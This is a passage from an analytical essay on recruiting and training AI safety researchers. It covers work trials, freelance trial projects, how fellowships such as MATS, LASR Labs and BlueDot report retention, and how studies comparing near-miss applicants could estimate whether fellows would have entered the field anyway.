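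One employer hired a third of the candidates in its work trials, and the other made offers to half. These rates depend mostly on how many finalists an employer invites for each vacancy, and they don't apply to engineers at METR.

Both organisations had to persuade some of their best candidates to apply. Muehlhauser thought it plausible that three of the five people hired would not have applied without encouragement, and the foundation had to convince two of its four trialists to apply. Personal emails may have done more to bring in new people than the trials did, but they only reach people the employer or its contacts already know about.

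### What trials cost, and whom they exclude

The main burden on most employers is staff time. If each finalist in a two-day trial needed eight hours from a host, three from other colleagues and four for a scoring meeting, five finalists would take 75 hours. That is almost two working weeks, and much of it would come from senior people, whom the field is short of. The Effective Altruism Foundation spent about 400 hours on its whole hiring round, or 200 for each job offer.

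Long trials cost far more. Open Philanthropy gave its trialists a salary, health insurance and help with moving, plus three months' severance if it didn't hire them. If all 12 finished and the eight who weren't hired took the severance, it paid 60 months of salary to make four hires, or 15 months per hire. Some of that money paid for useful work. Running 12 trials at once was also more stressful for the trialists than Muehlhauser had expected, and they weren't sure how the organisation would judge them. He expected future trials to be fewer and more tailored. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* describes the recruiting as a full-year effort.

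Visa rules can also keep people out of paid trials. METR (2026) says in an advert for an infrastructure engineer that it can probably sponsor an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, without the annual cap that applies to most companies. But sponsorship comes with the job, after the trial, so a candidate from abroad may be eligible for the job but unable to accept pay for the two-day trial that decides who gets it. This could affect many people, since about 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants in 2018, and 30% of the 58 who did best on its work tests, needed a US visa. FAR.AI can hire remotely in most countries and may find another way to test people who can't do a trial.

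The engineer from the bank could take two days' holiday for METR's trial. A week at FAR.AI would use up more of her leave, and she would have to check that her contract allows paid work for somebody else. She would almost certainly have to resign for a three-month trial. Palisade Research's *Palisade is hiring Research Engineers*, an earlier advert, called its one-to-three-week trial "a big ask" and offered to adapt it.

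Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew from Open Philanthropy's process, but this is less reassuring than Muehlhauser suggests. The figure leaves out anyone who saw before applying that they couldn't manage a three-month trial, and most applicants were eliminated before the trial became a practical problem. In the forum thread *Which EA orgs provide feedback on test tasks?*, the person who ran the round recalls more than 1,000 applicants, and 1% of 1,000 is ten people, nearly as many as took part in the trial.

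Employers can do more to fit trials around people's lives. Plane, another software company, lets candidates spread the trial days over evenings or weekends and says that their choice doesn't affect the result. It also gives them specific feedback. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had so many applicants that it offered feedback only to late-stage applicants who asked for it. An employer with five finalists can give feedback to all of them, and a page of honest comments would help the four who aren't hired find another job.

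### Small freelance projects as trials

Organisations can try someone out more cheaply by paying for a small piece of work when no job is on offer. *Plugging the generalist gap in AI safety with freelancers* (2026) makes this case for generalists. Emily, the freelancer who wrote it, had just received her first offer of paid work in AI safety and doubted that she would have got a full-time job by then. The organisation loses little money if a two-day project goes badly. If it goes well, the work is done, the freelancer has something to show, and either side can suggest more.

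The best objection, from a commenter who works in grantmaking, was that somebody inside the organisation has to define the project, write down the background and describe a good result, and the organisations most in need of help often have nobody free to do that. Two days' work doesn't justify careful vetting, but if the result is bad, somebody still has to find the problem, reassign the job and have it redone. Freelancers also tend to keep quiet about deeper problems they notice, and dealing with those problems is a large part of a good generalist's value. Another commenter warned that clients sometimes don't pay.

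Some of these difficulties are smaller in engineering. A request to reproduce a published result on a new model has a clear end, and a reviewer can check the code in less time than it took to write. If the bank allowed it, our engineer could do the work in the evenings without resigning, and the employer wouldn't need a vacancy. EquiStamp's contributors already pick up work in roughly this way. But the easier a task is to define, the less an employer learns about whether she could have chosen it herself. AI coding agents are also taking over more of these tasks.

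The proposal, which is still an idea, includes a directory of vetted freelancers and a pilot in which a few organisations would each commit to one project and give structured feedback. A commenter doubted that hesitant organisations would use the directory, and Emily agreed that she needed to test this rather than rely on their enthusiasm. The pilot would be a better test than the directory because it would show how many organisations were willing to pay for a project and how many asked the same person back.

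## How many fellows stay in the field

Fellowship programmes often report that about 80% of their former fellows work in AI safety. Consultancies and employers that run work trials have published nothing similar, so almost all the evidence about who stays comes from fellowships and the courses that lead to them.

The 80% figure is not yet a retention rate, which is the share of participants still working in AI safety or assurance a stated time after the programme. To calculate that rate, a programme has to specify which work it counts, how many people it started with and how long ago they finished.

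The same retention rate implies a longer average stay in the field if it is measured later. If former fellows leave at a steady rate and a share p remains after T years, they stay for T ÷ −ln(p) years on average. An 80% retention rate therefore implies an average stay of a little over two years if measured after six months, but more than 13 years if measured after three years.

Fellows don't leave at a steady rate. Those who can't find a job leave early, and those who settle into one tend to stay, so the two-year figure is probably too pessimistic. Still, a funder who hears only "80%" can't tell whether a programme's fellows soon leave or stay for a decade. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a model of how much research such programmes produce, uses a curve for this reason. For each point in a 60-year career, it multiplies the chance that a participant is still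 in AI by factors such as how much research she does and how relevant it is, then adds up the results.

### What MATS has found

MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2024. Of the 72 who replied (a 46% response rate), 78% were working on alignment.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 former fellows, 85 of whom didn't reply. Among those who did, 56 were working on alignment. The true share was therefore between 36% (56 of 157), if none of the other 85 were, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were. The gap between these limits always equals the share of people who didn't reply, here 54 percentage points.

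The true share is probably between the two limits. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it, but some who are still in it may be too busy to reply. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to be in the field as those who did, the true share was about 57%. If they were three quarters as likely, it was about 67%.

MATS's survey in the third quarter of 2025 got more replies (123), but probably from a smaller proportion of fellows, because MATS had grown. If MATS sent the survey to all of the roughly 450 fellows it had trained by then, about 27% replied, and the limits would be 73 percentage points apart.

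The results of this survey are also hard to interpret. MATS analysed 106 of the replies. Its table lists 83–100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation, but the text below it gives the figure as 50–80% or more at an AI safety nonprofit or company.

The table has another column for frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The percentages work out to about 101 of the 106 people at a safety organisation and about 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 would have to be at both. Someone on Anthropic's alignment team might reasonably tick both boxes. But the table also lists all 18 people in group 8.1, MATS's number for the extension of its summer 2025 programme, as being at a frontier lab. These people had barely begun the extension when they answered, if they had begun it at all, so they can't all have had jobs at AI companies.

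The columns therefore probably count something broader than a current job, such as any connection with an organisation, unless MATS made a mistake when it coded the answers as yes or no. The 50–80% range in the text is safer to quote, though confirming it would require the individual answers.

Neither range shows how many people stay. Of the 106 respondents, 33 came from the summer 2025 programme or its extension and had hardly had time to leave. MATS analysed only the fourth cohort onwards, so it left out the other 17 replies. Those were presumably from the earliest fellows, who had had the most time to leave.

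The 80% figure comes from advertisements. When MATS invited applications for its ninth cohort in 2025, it said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. This cut-off improves on the survey because it excludes people who had only just finished. MATS doesn't explain how it found out where everyone worked, but it must have used more than the survey, because it counted over 200 former fellows at Anthropic, METR and other organisations, and only 123 people had replied to the survey.

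MATS repeated the figure as "about 80% of alumni" when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. By then, it had trained 446 fellows. If the newer figure includes the latest graduates, some of whom were still on MATS's own extension, 80% was easier to reach than it was for the older figure.

MATS has published one retention figure with a clear follow-up time. It reported that about five months after the programme, 61% of the 36 fellows on its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The retention rate is therefore 61% or 83%, depending on whether part-time work counts. A third of the 36 were doing independent research, which often depends on a grant that runs out after a few months. These fellows had also passed a second round of selection to get the extension, so one would expect them to do better than the average fellow.

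### Chris Clay's 647 profiles

Chris Clay made the broadest attempt to check where fellows go without relying on the programmes. He went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had done at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Pivotal, Apart and PIBBSS. Some of the nine, such as GovAI and Talos, train people mainly for governance, and Tarbell trains journalists.

Clay estimated that around 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He found it encouraging that this was close to MATS's own figure, but MATS fellows make up a third of his dataset, so the two figures partly cover the same people.

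He also warned readers not to rely on the estimate. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. When a reader asked for his definition, he said he hadn't used a formal one. Another person could read the same profiles and get 70% or 85%.

People who don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn are a bigger problem. Clay thinks he found between a third and a half of all alumni. If he found half, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, a range about as wide as the 2024 survey's. If he found a third, it could be anywhere from 27% to 93%. One reader pointed out that he had found only 218 of the 446 fellows MATS claims, and suggested that people who leave AI safety may drop MATS from their profiles because it means little to their new employers. Senior people might also remove it to avoid messages from strangers. The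 reader thought the explanation about people leaving the field was more likely, which would mean the 80% is too high.

Clay's figures on repeat fellowships are more reliable, because he only had to count what people listed. He found that 11.1% of fellows did another fellowship after the one he was tracking, and 12.4% had done one before.

| Fellowship | People found | Did another fellowship before | Did another afterwards |
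|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thought the 11.1% looked inefficient, since he had picked fellowships that should lead straight to a job. Readers were less worried. One compared repeat fellowships to students doing several internships before they graduate, and another thought some people need six months of funding and mentoring instead of three. Someone else wondered whether people take a second fellowship mainly for the stipend. If so, a grant would serve them equally well and free the mentor to take on a newcomer.

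Fellows who move on to another fellowship are hard to classify when measuring retention. An ERA fellow who goes on to MATS is still in the field, but nobody has hired her yet. If ERA and MATS both count her as a success, anyone who adds up their results will count her twice. The nine fellowships' numbers add up to 665, which is 18 more than Clay's total, presumably because some people did two of them.

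### What the other programmes claim

LASR Labs reports the highest figure. In its call for applications for winter 2027, it says 90% of alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". It doesn't say how many alumni there are or when it checked. It gave the same figure in an earlier call, so either later fellows entered the field at about the same rate as earlier ones or LASR Labs didn't update the figure.

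LASR's 90% figure covers fellows who have "gone on to" work in AI safety, so it would include someone who spent six months at a safety organisation and then returned to a job at a bank. It therefore can't show whether people stay in the field. It also isn't limited to technical work, since LASR's examples of employers include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the EU's AI Act office.

In an appeal for donations, Talos Network says that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. This is the number who entered the field rather than how many stayed. Talos arranges six-month paid placements for its best fellows and doesn't say whether it counts these as roles. The 70% is a poor guide to what happens to machine-learning engineers, who have different employers and can often earn far more outside the field.

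BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. The claim comes without a definition of "impactful" or the number of graduates BlueDot checked. A broad definition could include jobs outside AI safety, such as one in global health.

BlueDot has done much better than this before. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* followed all 342 people on that year's course. Staff used the application forms to estimate that 18 of them already worked on AI safety when they were accepted. They then looked everyone up online and sent out a survey in January 2024. They found that 123, or 36%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety. (BlueDot rounds this to 37%.)

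BlueDot's 36% is hard to compare with LASR's 90% because BlueDot was running an introductory course, which many people take just to find out whether the subject interests them. BlueDot also included everyone in the calculation, even people it could find no trace of in AI safety. A programme that counts only survey respondents will nearly always report a higher share.

| Programme | Reported share | Work that counts | Out of how many | Time since the programme |
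|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2025 claim | 80% | AI safety or security | Alumni from before 2025, number not given | More than six months |
| MATS, 2024 extension | 61% | Full-time AI safety | 36 | About 5 months |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Any past or present work in AI safety or security | Not given | Not given |
| Talos Network | 70% | A move into AI policy or safety | 83 | Varies, up to about 3 years |
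| BlueDot Impact, current claim | 25% | "Impactful roles" | Not given | Up to 6 months |
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | 36% | Roughly full-time AI safety | 342 | About 1 to 2 years |

*ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* (Li, JamesH and Fox, 2024) evaluated that round of the ARENA skills bootcamp by four criteria, one of which was whether it sped up participants' move into AI safety. This criterion doesn't measure how many participants stay, since someone could enter the field a year sooner and still leave after six months.

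ML4Good published an impact assessment in 2026 that it had originally written for a funding application. It decided which outcomes to measure before surveying its alumni, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the programme look best. It also published its response rate and tried to estimate what had happened to people who didn't reply. That estimate needs an assumption, as the 57% and 67% for MATS did, but readers can see the assumption and change it. To help get its surveys completed, ML4Good asks participants to commit to them when they apply.

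### Does a job at an AI company count?

These programmes mostly count safety work at an AI company as staying in the field. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its alumni's employers, and LASR mentions the OpenAI team that evaluates dangerous capabilities.

Some people think a safety job at an AI company shouldn't count as staying in the field. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that engineers who go to OpenAI or Anthropic may help those companies scale their technology. The companies can also point to their alignment work to seem careful, which helps them avoid stricter rules and recruit more idealistic engineers. On this view, a fellowship that sends its best people to Anthropic could make matters worse even if every one of them joins a safety team.

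The counterargument is that somebody has to make these particular systems safe, and people inside the companies can examine them more closely than almost anyone outside. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw before release has done safety work, whoever pays her. She may also have some influence over what her employer does.

It makes sense to measure retention by the work people do and to treat their employer's overall effect on the world as a separate question. By this measure, an alignment researcher at Anthropic has stayed in the field, while a former fellow who does capabilities work there, which means making AI systems more powerful, has left it. But programmes should report the number of fellows at AI companies separately, so that a funder who thinks these jobs do harm can subtract them.

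Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the people in his dataset, or around 30, worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams. He gave this figure after a reader called it the biggest unanswered question about his results. The low figure suggests that fellowships aren't mainly a route into capabilities work, but it is as rough as his 80% figure. Clay left out only people whose profiles explicitly placed them on a safety team. Many engineers at these companies have job titles that don't show whether they work on safety, so some of the 30 may do safety work. The estimate may also miss people who moved from safety to capabilities without updating their profiles.

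That second group is the hardest to find. Someone who changes teams inside Anthropic often keeps the same title, so a programme that checks LinkedIn once a year will record her as having stayed in the field. To learn about the move, it would have to ask her or someone who works with her.

Some work is also hard to classify as safety work or not. Companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models better behaved and easier to sell, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether this has been good for safety. Researchers running a retention survey can't settle that, but they could ask people what their project is meant to achieve and count the doubtful cases separately.

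The choice of definition can change the result more than a few people leaving would. The following numbers are invented, for 100 former fellows two years after their programme:

| What they are doing | Number |
|---|---|
| Technical research at a safety nonprofit or government institute | 35 |
| Technical research on an AI company's safety team | 20 |
| Independent safety research on a short grant | 8 |
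| Operations or programme management at a safety organisation | 7 |
| Another fellowship | 5 |
| Other work at an AI company | 5 |
| Something else | 20 |

The reported share of fellows who stay in the field depends on which jobs are counted, even when the information about where each fellow worked is accurate. A programme that counted everyone connected with AI safety would report 75%. If it counted only people employed to do technical research, it would report 55%, and a critic who also excluded people working at AI companies would report 35%.

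Assurance raises a similar problem. If the engineer from the bank finishes her fellowship and joins a firm that tests credit-scoring models, she counts towards retention as defined here because she has stayed in AI assurance. A fellowship that wanted her to work on the most capable AI systems might record her as having left. The fellowship could report the two fields separately, which would also show whether assurance firms are hiring people that research groups don't.

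### Following the same people for three years

A programme could avoid most of these difficulties by following each cohort and reporting how many fellows are in the field 12, 24 and 36 months after the fellowship ends. It should report this as a percentage of everyone who started, including those who dropped out, and show the people staff can't trace in a separate column.

For an invented cohort of 100, the results might look like this:

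| Months after the programme | In the field | Not in the field | Not traced | Limits on the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 78 | 14 | 8 | 78–86% |
| 24 | 68 | 21 | 11 | 68–79% |
| 36 | 61 | 26 | 13 | 61–74% |

These limits are much narrower than those for the 2024 MATS survey because staff would search online for anyone who didn't reply, as BlueDot did. The table also shows when people leave. If most leave in the first year, fellows are probably struggling to find jobs, and the programme might do better to spend more on placement. If most leave in the third year, the problem may be the jobs themselves.

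Counting all alumni on a single date hides how many leave the field over time, especially in a growing programme. Suppose that 85% of each cohort is in the field after one year, 70% after two and 55% after three. If the programme trained 50 people three years ago, 100 two years ago and 200 last year, 76% of its alumni are in the field today. If it doubles in size again, recent fellows will keep that percentage high, even though only 55% of each cohort is still in the field after three years.

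The programme also has to decide what date to measure retention from. Most MATS fellows continue into the extension, so a year after the main programme some will have only just stopped receiving a stipend. Measuring from the end of each fellow's funding would show whether anyone else was willing to pay them. Further fellowships and short grants could be reported separately for the same reason.

Fellows may also leave the field and come back. A fellow who spends her second year finishing an unrelated PhD and her third at METR would be out of the field at 24 months and back in it at 36. Counting her as a permanent loss at 24 months would be wrong, as would counting her as someone who never left. Recording the date of each job change would capture these moves and show how many fellows never had a job in the field.

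MATS could publish its first 12-, 24- and 36-month figures now, without waiting until 2029. By October 2026, one year had passed since its summer 2025 programme, two since summer 2024 and three since summer 2023. Figures from these three cohorts would describe different groups of people, but the summer 2023 cohort could supply all three figures if its members' profiles give the dates of their past jobs. Two people could check a cohort of that age in a few days by classifying every profile separately and then discussing only the cases on which they disagreed.

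## Whether fellows would have entered the field anyway

A retention rate shows where fellows work now, but not where they would have worked without the fellowship. Suppose the engineer from the bank finishes MATS and METR hires her. METR might have hired her without MATS, only a few months later. Or she might have been chosen over an equally good candidate, who then went to a software company. MATS could count her as a success either way, although the field would have been no smaller without it.

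A placement makes the field bigger only if the fellow would not have entered it otherwise and the post would not have gone to somebody equally good. If 80 of a programme's 100 former fellows work in the field, it can truthfully advertise an 80% placement rate. But if 60 of those 80 would have entered the field anyway, the fellowship brought in only 20. If equally good outsiders would have filled half of those 20 posts, the field gained ten people.

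### What the programmes have published

*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 audit by Laura Thomas-Walters, looked for evidence on whether fellows would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the 17 programmes she audited. She used AI to find the programmes' claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

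| What a programme might publish | Programmes that did, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

Programmes that mention their counterfactual effect (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them) rely on asking participants. Yet according to the audit, all 17 programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each could find out what happened to the applicants who scored just below the admission cutoff.

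The zero in the table covers only published work. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but never released them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any included a comparison group. ML4Good, which isn't on the list of 17, says it aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

AI Safety Camp, which runs on very little money, is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. According to Thomas-Walters, the richest programmes tended to share the least. Kidd thought the camp had commissioned the assessment because its fundraising was going badly, while better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same. Both may be right, in which case programmes will keep publishing little until funders ask for more.

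### What fellows say they would have done

In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters calls this possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report. She argues that people keen enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field without the program.

I would expect some of that to be true of any selective programme, but the answer is weak evidence for it.

 

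MATS asked fellows about the stipend rather than the programme as a whole. A fellow who could have managed without the stipend might still not have entered the field without a mentor. Her answer is therefore better evidence that MATS could reduce some stipends than that fellows would have entered the field anyway.

In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the effect of MATS hard to estimate. Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance that the paper depended on MATS and "probably" means 80%. Then about 23% of the papers depended on MATS if everyone in the 78% chose "possibly", and about 62% did if they all chose "probably". MATS could narrow this range by publishing the two answers separately.

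Kidd also quotes two founders. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thinks the research agenda of his organisation, Timaeus, would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. These statements deserve more weight than a survey answer because a founder knows what he was planning at the time and other people can check parts of the story, although Kidd chose which founders to quote.

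Most fellows have to guess whether they would have entered the field without the programme. A grateful fellow may give it too much credit, while one who is now doing well at Anthropic may feel she would have managed alone. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so the organisers never learn which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

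### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

Arb Research, a research consultancy, surveyed AI Safety Camp participants and traced their careers, looking for people whose involvement in AI safety rose sharply after the camp. It estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the camp.

Arb credits the camp with five to ten new researchers for every 100 people who attend. This is far below the 80% or 90% that fellowships advertise, but fellowships count everyone who works in the field, while Arb tried to exclude those who would have entered it anyway. No fellowship has published a comparable figure.

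The main caveat, which Arb itself gave, is that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so someone whose involvement jumped afterwards may not have needed it. People often apply to a programme like this just after deciding to change career, so their involvement would probably have risen over the following year whether or not they got in. A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole rise to the camp.

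The estimate could also be too low, because a student participant who joins the field three years later might not have been counted yet. The camp began when there were few other ways into the field, so its effect on early participants may differ from its effect on people who can now choose among many programmes. The 5–10% figure is an informed judgement about individual careers, made without a comparison group.

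### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which estimates a programme's effect by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoff. Scores are noisy, so whether a borderline applicant gets in depends a lot on luck. If the two groups were alike when they applied and differ later, the programme is the most likely reason.

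A study would go like this:

1. Researchers fix the outcome before they see any data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary outcome.
2. They collect the scores of everyone near the cutoff. Programmes gathered these scores to choose fellows, so they need applicants' consent, or a documented legal justification, before using them for research.
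3. They check that the groups match. Age, experience and past publications should be similar on both sides. A pile-up of applicants just above the line would suggest that reviewers had nudged their favourites over it.
4. They find out what everyone is doing, using the same method for both groups. LinkedIn and conference proceedings are public, so this doesn't require a survey. Ideally, whoever classifies the jobs doesn't know who was a fellow.
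5. They plot the share of people in the field against the score and fit a line on each side of the cutoff. The jump between the two lines at the cutoff shows the effect of an offer.
6. They allow for people who turned down an offer or got in with a lower score, by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in participation.

In an invented example, a programme has an admissions cutoff of 7 out of 10. Of the people it admitted, 70% now work in the field, compared with 30% of those it rejected, a gap of 40 percentage points. But based on the fitted lines, the share is 46% just below the cutoff and 58% just above it, a jump of only 12 points. If 80% of the people just above the cutoff took part and nobody below it did, the effect on those who took part is 12 ÷ 0.8, or 15 points. Most of the 40-point gap probably arose because the programme selected stronger applicants.

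This would be harder to do at MATS than the audit implies, because mentors make the final choice. In summer 2026, they ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who reached them in the normal way. Almost nobody just above or just below the score line therefore became a fellow, so comparing the two groups can't measure the effect of the fellowship.

Researchers could make a better comparison between the last person to get an offer in each stream and the first person on its waiting list. A mentor preferred one to the other for some reason, so this isn't as good as random assignment, but the two are much more alike than fellows and ordinary rejected applicants.

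Rejected applicants also don't sit still. They may reapply, or join LASR Labs or SPAR instead. If many of them do, the study measures how much better MATS is than the next programme on the applicant's list. That suits a funder deciding whether to pay for another round of MATS, but it would understate what fellowships do as a group.

### How many people a study would need

For a plain comparison of two equal groups, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is roughly:

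Difference = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

n is the number of people in each group, and p is the share who end up in the field. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, for 80% power, which means the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five.

With 60 people on each side and half of them in the field, the formula gives 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ 60), or about 26 percentage points. With 600 on each side, it gives about 8 points.

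A regression discontinuity design needs more people than this because it estimates the two lines at the cutoff, where each line ends. If applicants are spread evenly across the range of scores and the lines are straight, the uncertainty doubles.

| People on each side | Plain comparison | Regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36 points | 72 points |
| 60 | 26 points | 51 points |
| 120 | 18 points | 36 points |
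| 600 | 8 points | 16 points |

(The largest figures are somewhat too high, because outcomes vary less when nearly everybody in a group is in the field.)

A study of one cohort would be too small to detect most plausible effects. Suppose researchers compared 60 fellows with 60 near misses and found a difference of 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −8 to 28, so the fellowship might do nothing or be very effective. A careless reader could take "not statistically significant" to mean that the programme had failed.

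Thomas-Walters accepts that most programmes are too small on their own and wants them to pool their data. If 30% of the 2,000 or so people completing research fellowships in 2026 were near a cutoff, that would supply 600 people for one side of the comparison within a year. The programmes would need to define the outcome the same way and measure each applicant's distance from their own cutoff. Pooling would also give an average, which could hide one excellent programme among several useless ones.

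### Kidd's objections

Kidd says MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there anyway. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

In the example of 100 fellows, 60 would have entered the field anyway. If each of them starts six months sooner, together they do 30 extra years of work. The ten people the field gains would do 50 years of work if each stayed for five years. A study that only checked who was in the field after three years would miss the 30 extra years from people starting sooner.

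But speed is easy to measure because, as Thomas-Walters replied, researchers can observe how long each person takes to get a first job in the field. It would be better to count the months of safety work each applicant does in the three years after the decision, which would capture both people who start sooner and people who would otherwise never have started. If that figure has a standard deviation of ten months, 60 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about five months.

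Kidd's other objections were to a different proposal, from a commenter with a background in global health, that MATS fill one round by lottery from among its best applicants. Kidd replied that mentors are unpaid and the best of them want only the best fellows, so MATS can't impose anyone on them. He thinks AI as capable as people at most tasks may be only a few years away, which makes a weaker cohort a bigger loss. He added that the results he cares about most, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

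These objections don't apply to a study of past applicants, because it wouldn't change who gets in. It also wouldn't have to wait, since the summer 2024 cohort finished two years ago.

His case against a lottery is stronger, though MATS's analysis weakens it. If ranking the top fifth of applicants is largely guesswork, as MATS thinks, the programme would lose very little by choosing at random between people a mentor rates equally. Suppose mentors named 40 such people each round for the last 20 places. Three rounds would yield 60 fellows and 60 comparable people without a place, enough to detect a difference of 26 points without the assumptions about cutoffs. Some commenters thought a lottery would be unfair to applicants, while others thought it fairer than pretending to know who was better, provided the programme announced it in advance.

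### Exceptional fellows and the value of screening

A few fellows may account for most of a programme's impact, and a study of borderline applicants would not include them. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good said that the organisation ran its bootcamps largely for the best three of about 15 participants, and that these three often achieved more than the other 12 combined.

Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so the programme may make the most difference for applicants near the admission cutoff. That is plausible for someone who would otherwise have gone straight to METR, but less convincing for founders. If Hobbhahn is right about Apollo, one fellow's counterfactual effect included a whole organisation and its jobs, which even a good study of the 120th and 121st applicants would miss.

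So the result would be more useful for some decisions than others. A funder deciding whether MATS should take 130 fellows instead of 120 needs to know the effect on people near the admission cutoff, while one deciding whether MATS should exist also needs to know the effect on the few best fellows. There are too few of these for statistics, but someone could write up each case, including the job offers and plans the person had before being admitted.

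Fellowships may also be useful to employers even if every fellow would have entered the field anyway. An employer with hundreds of applicants can start with the former fellows, whom a program has already selected and a mentor has observed for three months. Hiring managers could estimate roughly what they would have spent to find the same person. If easier hiring is the main benefit, though, a shared assessment for job applicants might provide it for much less than the cost of a stipend, housing and a mentor's time.

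### What such comparisons have found elsewhere

Researchers have made comparisons of this kind in government, science and business. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) covers four American fellowships that place people in government. It uses online career profiles to follow 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 cohorts. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but never took up a fellowship.

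The study used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how much each group changed. For example, if fellows were 5 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government before applying and 35 points more likely afterwards, the estimated effect would be 30 points. The real estimate was also 30 points in the year after the fellowship. The gap narrowed with time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began.

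That is a large effect, but 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point in the following years. Assuming that none of the rejected candidates did so would have greatly overstated the programme's effect.

The 30 points probably don't apply to AI safety. Public-sector fellows spend one or two years in government jobs, and some agencies can hire them directly at the end. A MATS fellow has a stipend for ten or twelve weeks and then has to find an employer.

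The finalists who did not become fellows may also have been weaker or less determined candidates. In the Presidential Management Fellows Program, one of the four, finalists had to find a federal agency willing to take them. Roll Call's *Staffers Left Behind* (2014) reported that only 215 of the 668 finalists from 2013 had found a post by late February 2014. One had met almost 100 people in six months of unemployment before he gave up and joined an international development organisation. When agencies choose among the finalists, those not chosen differ from the fellows in ways their earlier careers may not show.

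*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) makes a cleaner comparison, between applicants who scored just above and just below a strict cutoff for €250,000 grants from the main Dutch research funder to recent PhDs. Of those just above the cutoff, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below it. The narrow winners were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%).

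Yet the grant didn't raise the winners' publications or citations. Part of the 16-point gap arose because fewer narrow losers applied for the later grant (40%, compared with 59% of narrow winners). If the losers had applied as often as the winners, the gap would have been 5 to 8 points smaller, depending on which group's success rate one uses.

Both findings matter for fellowships. A place at MATS could help someone's career without improving her research, because employers recognise the name. Rejection may also put people off the field. If the engineer from the bank misses by one place and gives up on AI safety as a result, comparing fellows with near misses will overstate the benefit of MATS, because part of the difference will be the harm that rejection did to her. Bol and colleagues suggest telling people who narrowly miss out how close they came, which would take a fellowship almost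 no effort.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a much larger replication covering 14 grant programmes in Europe and North America, found a smaller effect. It is a preprint that has been reviewed but not yet revised. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of losers won a later grant. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. So most of the 11-point gap reflected differences that already existed between winners and losers. Even with 1,699 people near the cutoff, the study was too small to establish the remaining difference with confidence.

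Of the programmes studied, Start-Up Chile is the most like a fellowship. This government programme gives new companies about $40,000 and six months of shared office space. *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) covers 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than rejected applicants to raise money afterwards. But when the researchers isolated the effect of ranking above the selection cutoff, they found no significant benefit from the cash and office space.

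That doesn't prove the programme had no effect. It didn't follow its ranking strictly, and applicants just above the cutoff were only about 16 percentage points more likely to take part than those just below it. Estimating the effect of taking part means dividing the difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.16, which multiplies any error in that difference by about six. The estimates varied widely, and some were negative. Researchers would face the same problem if they used MATS's score cutoff.

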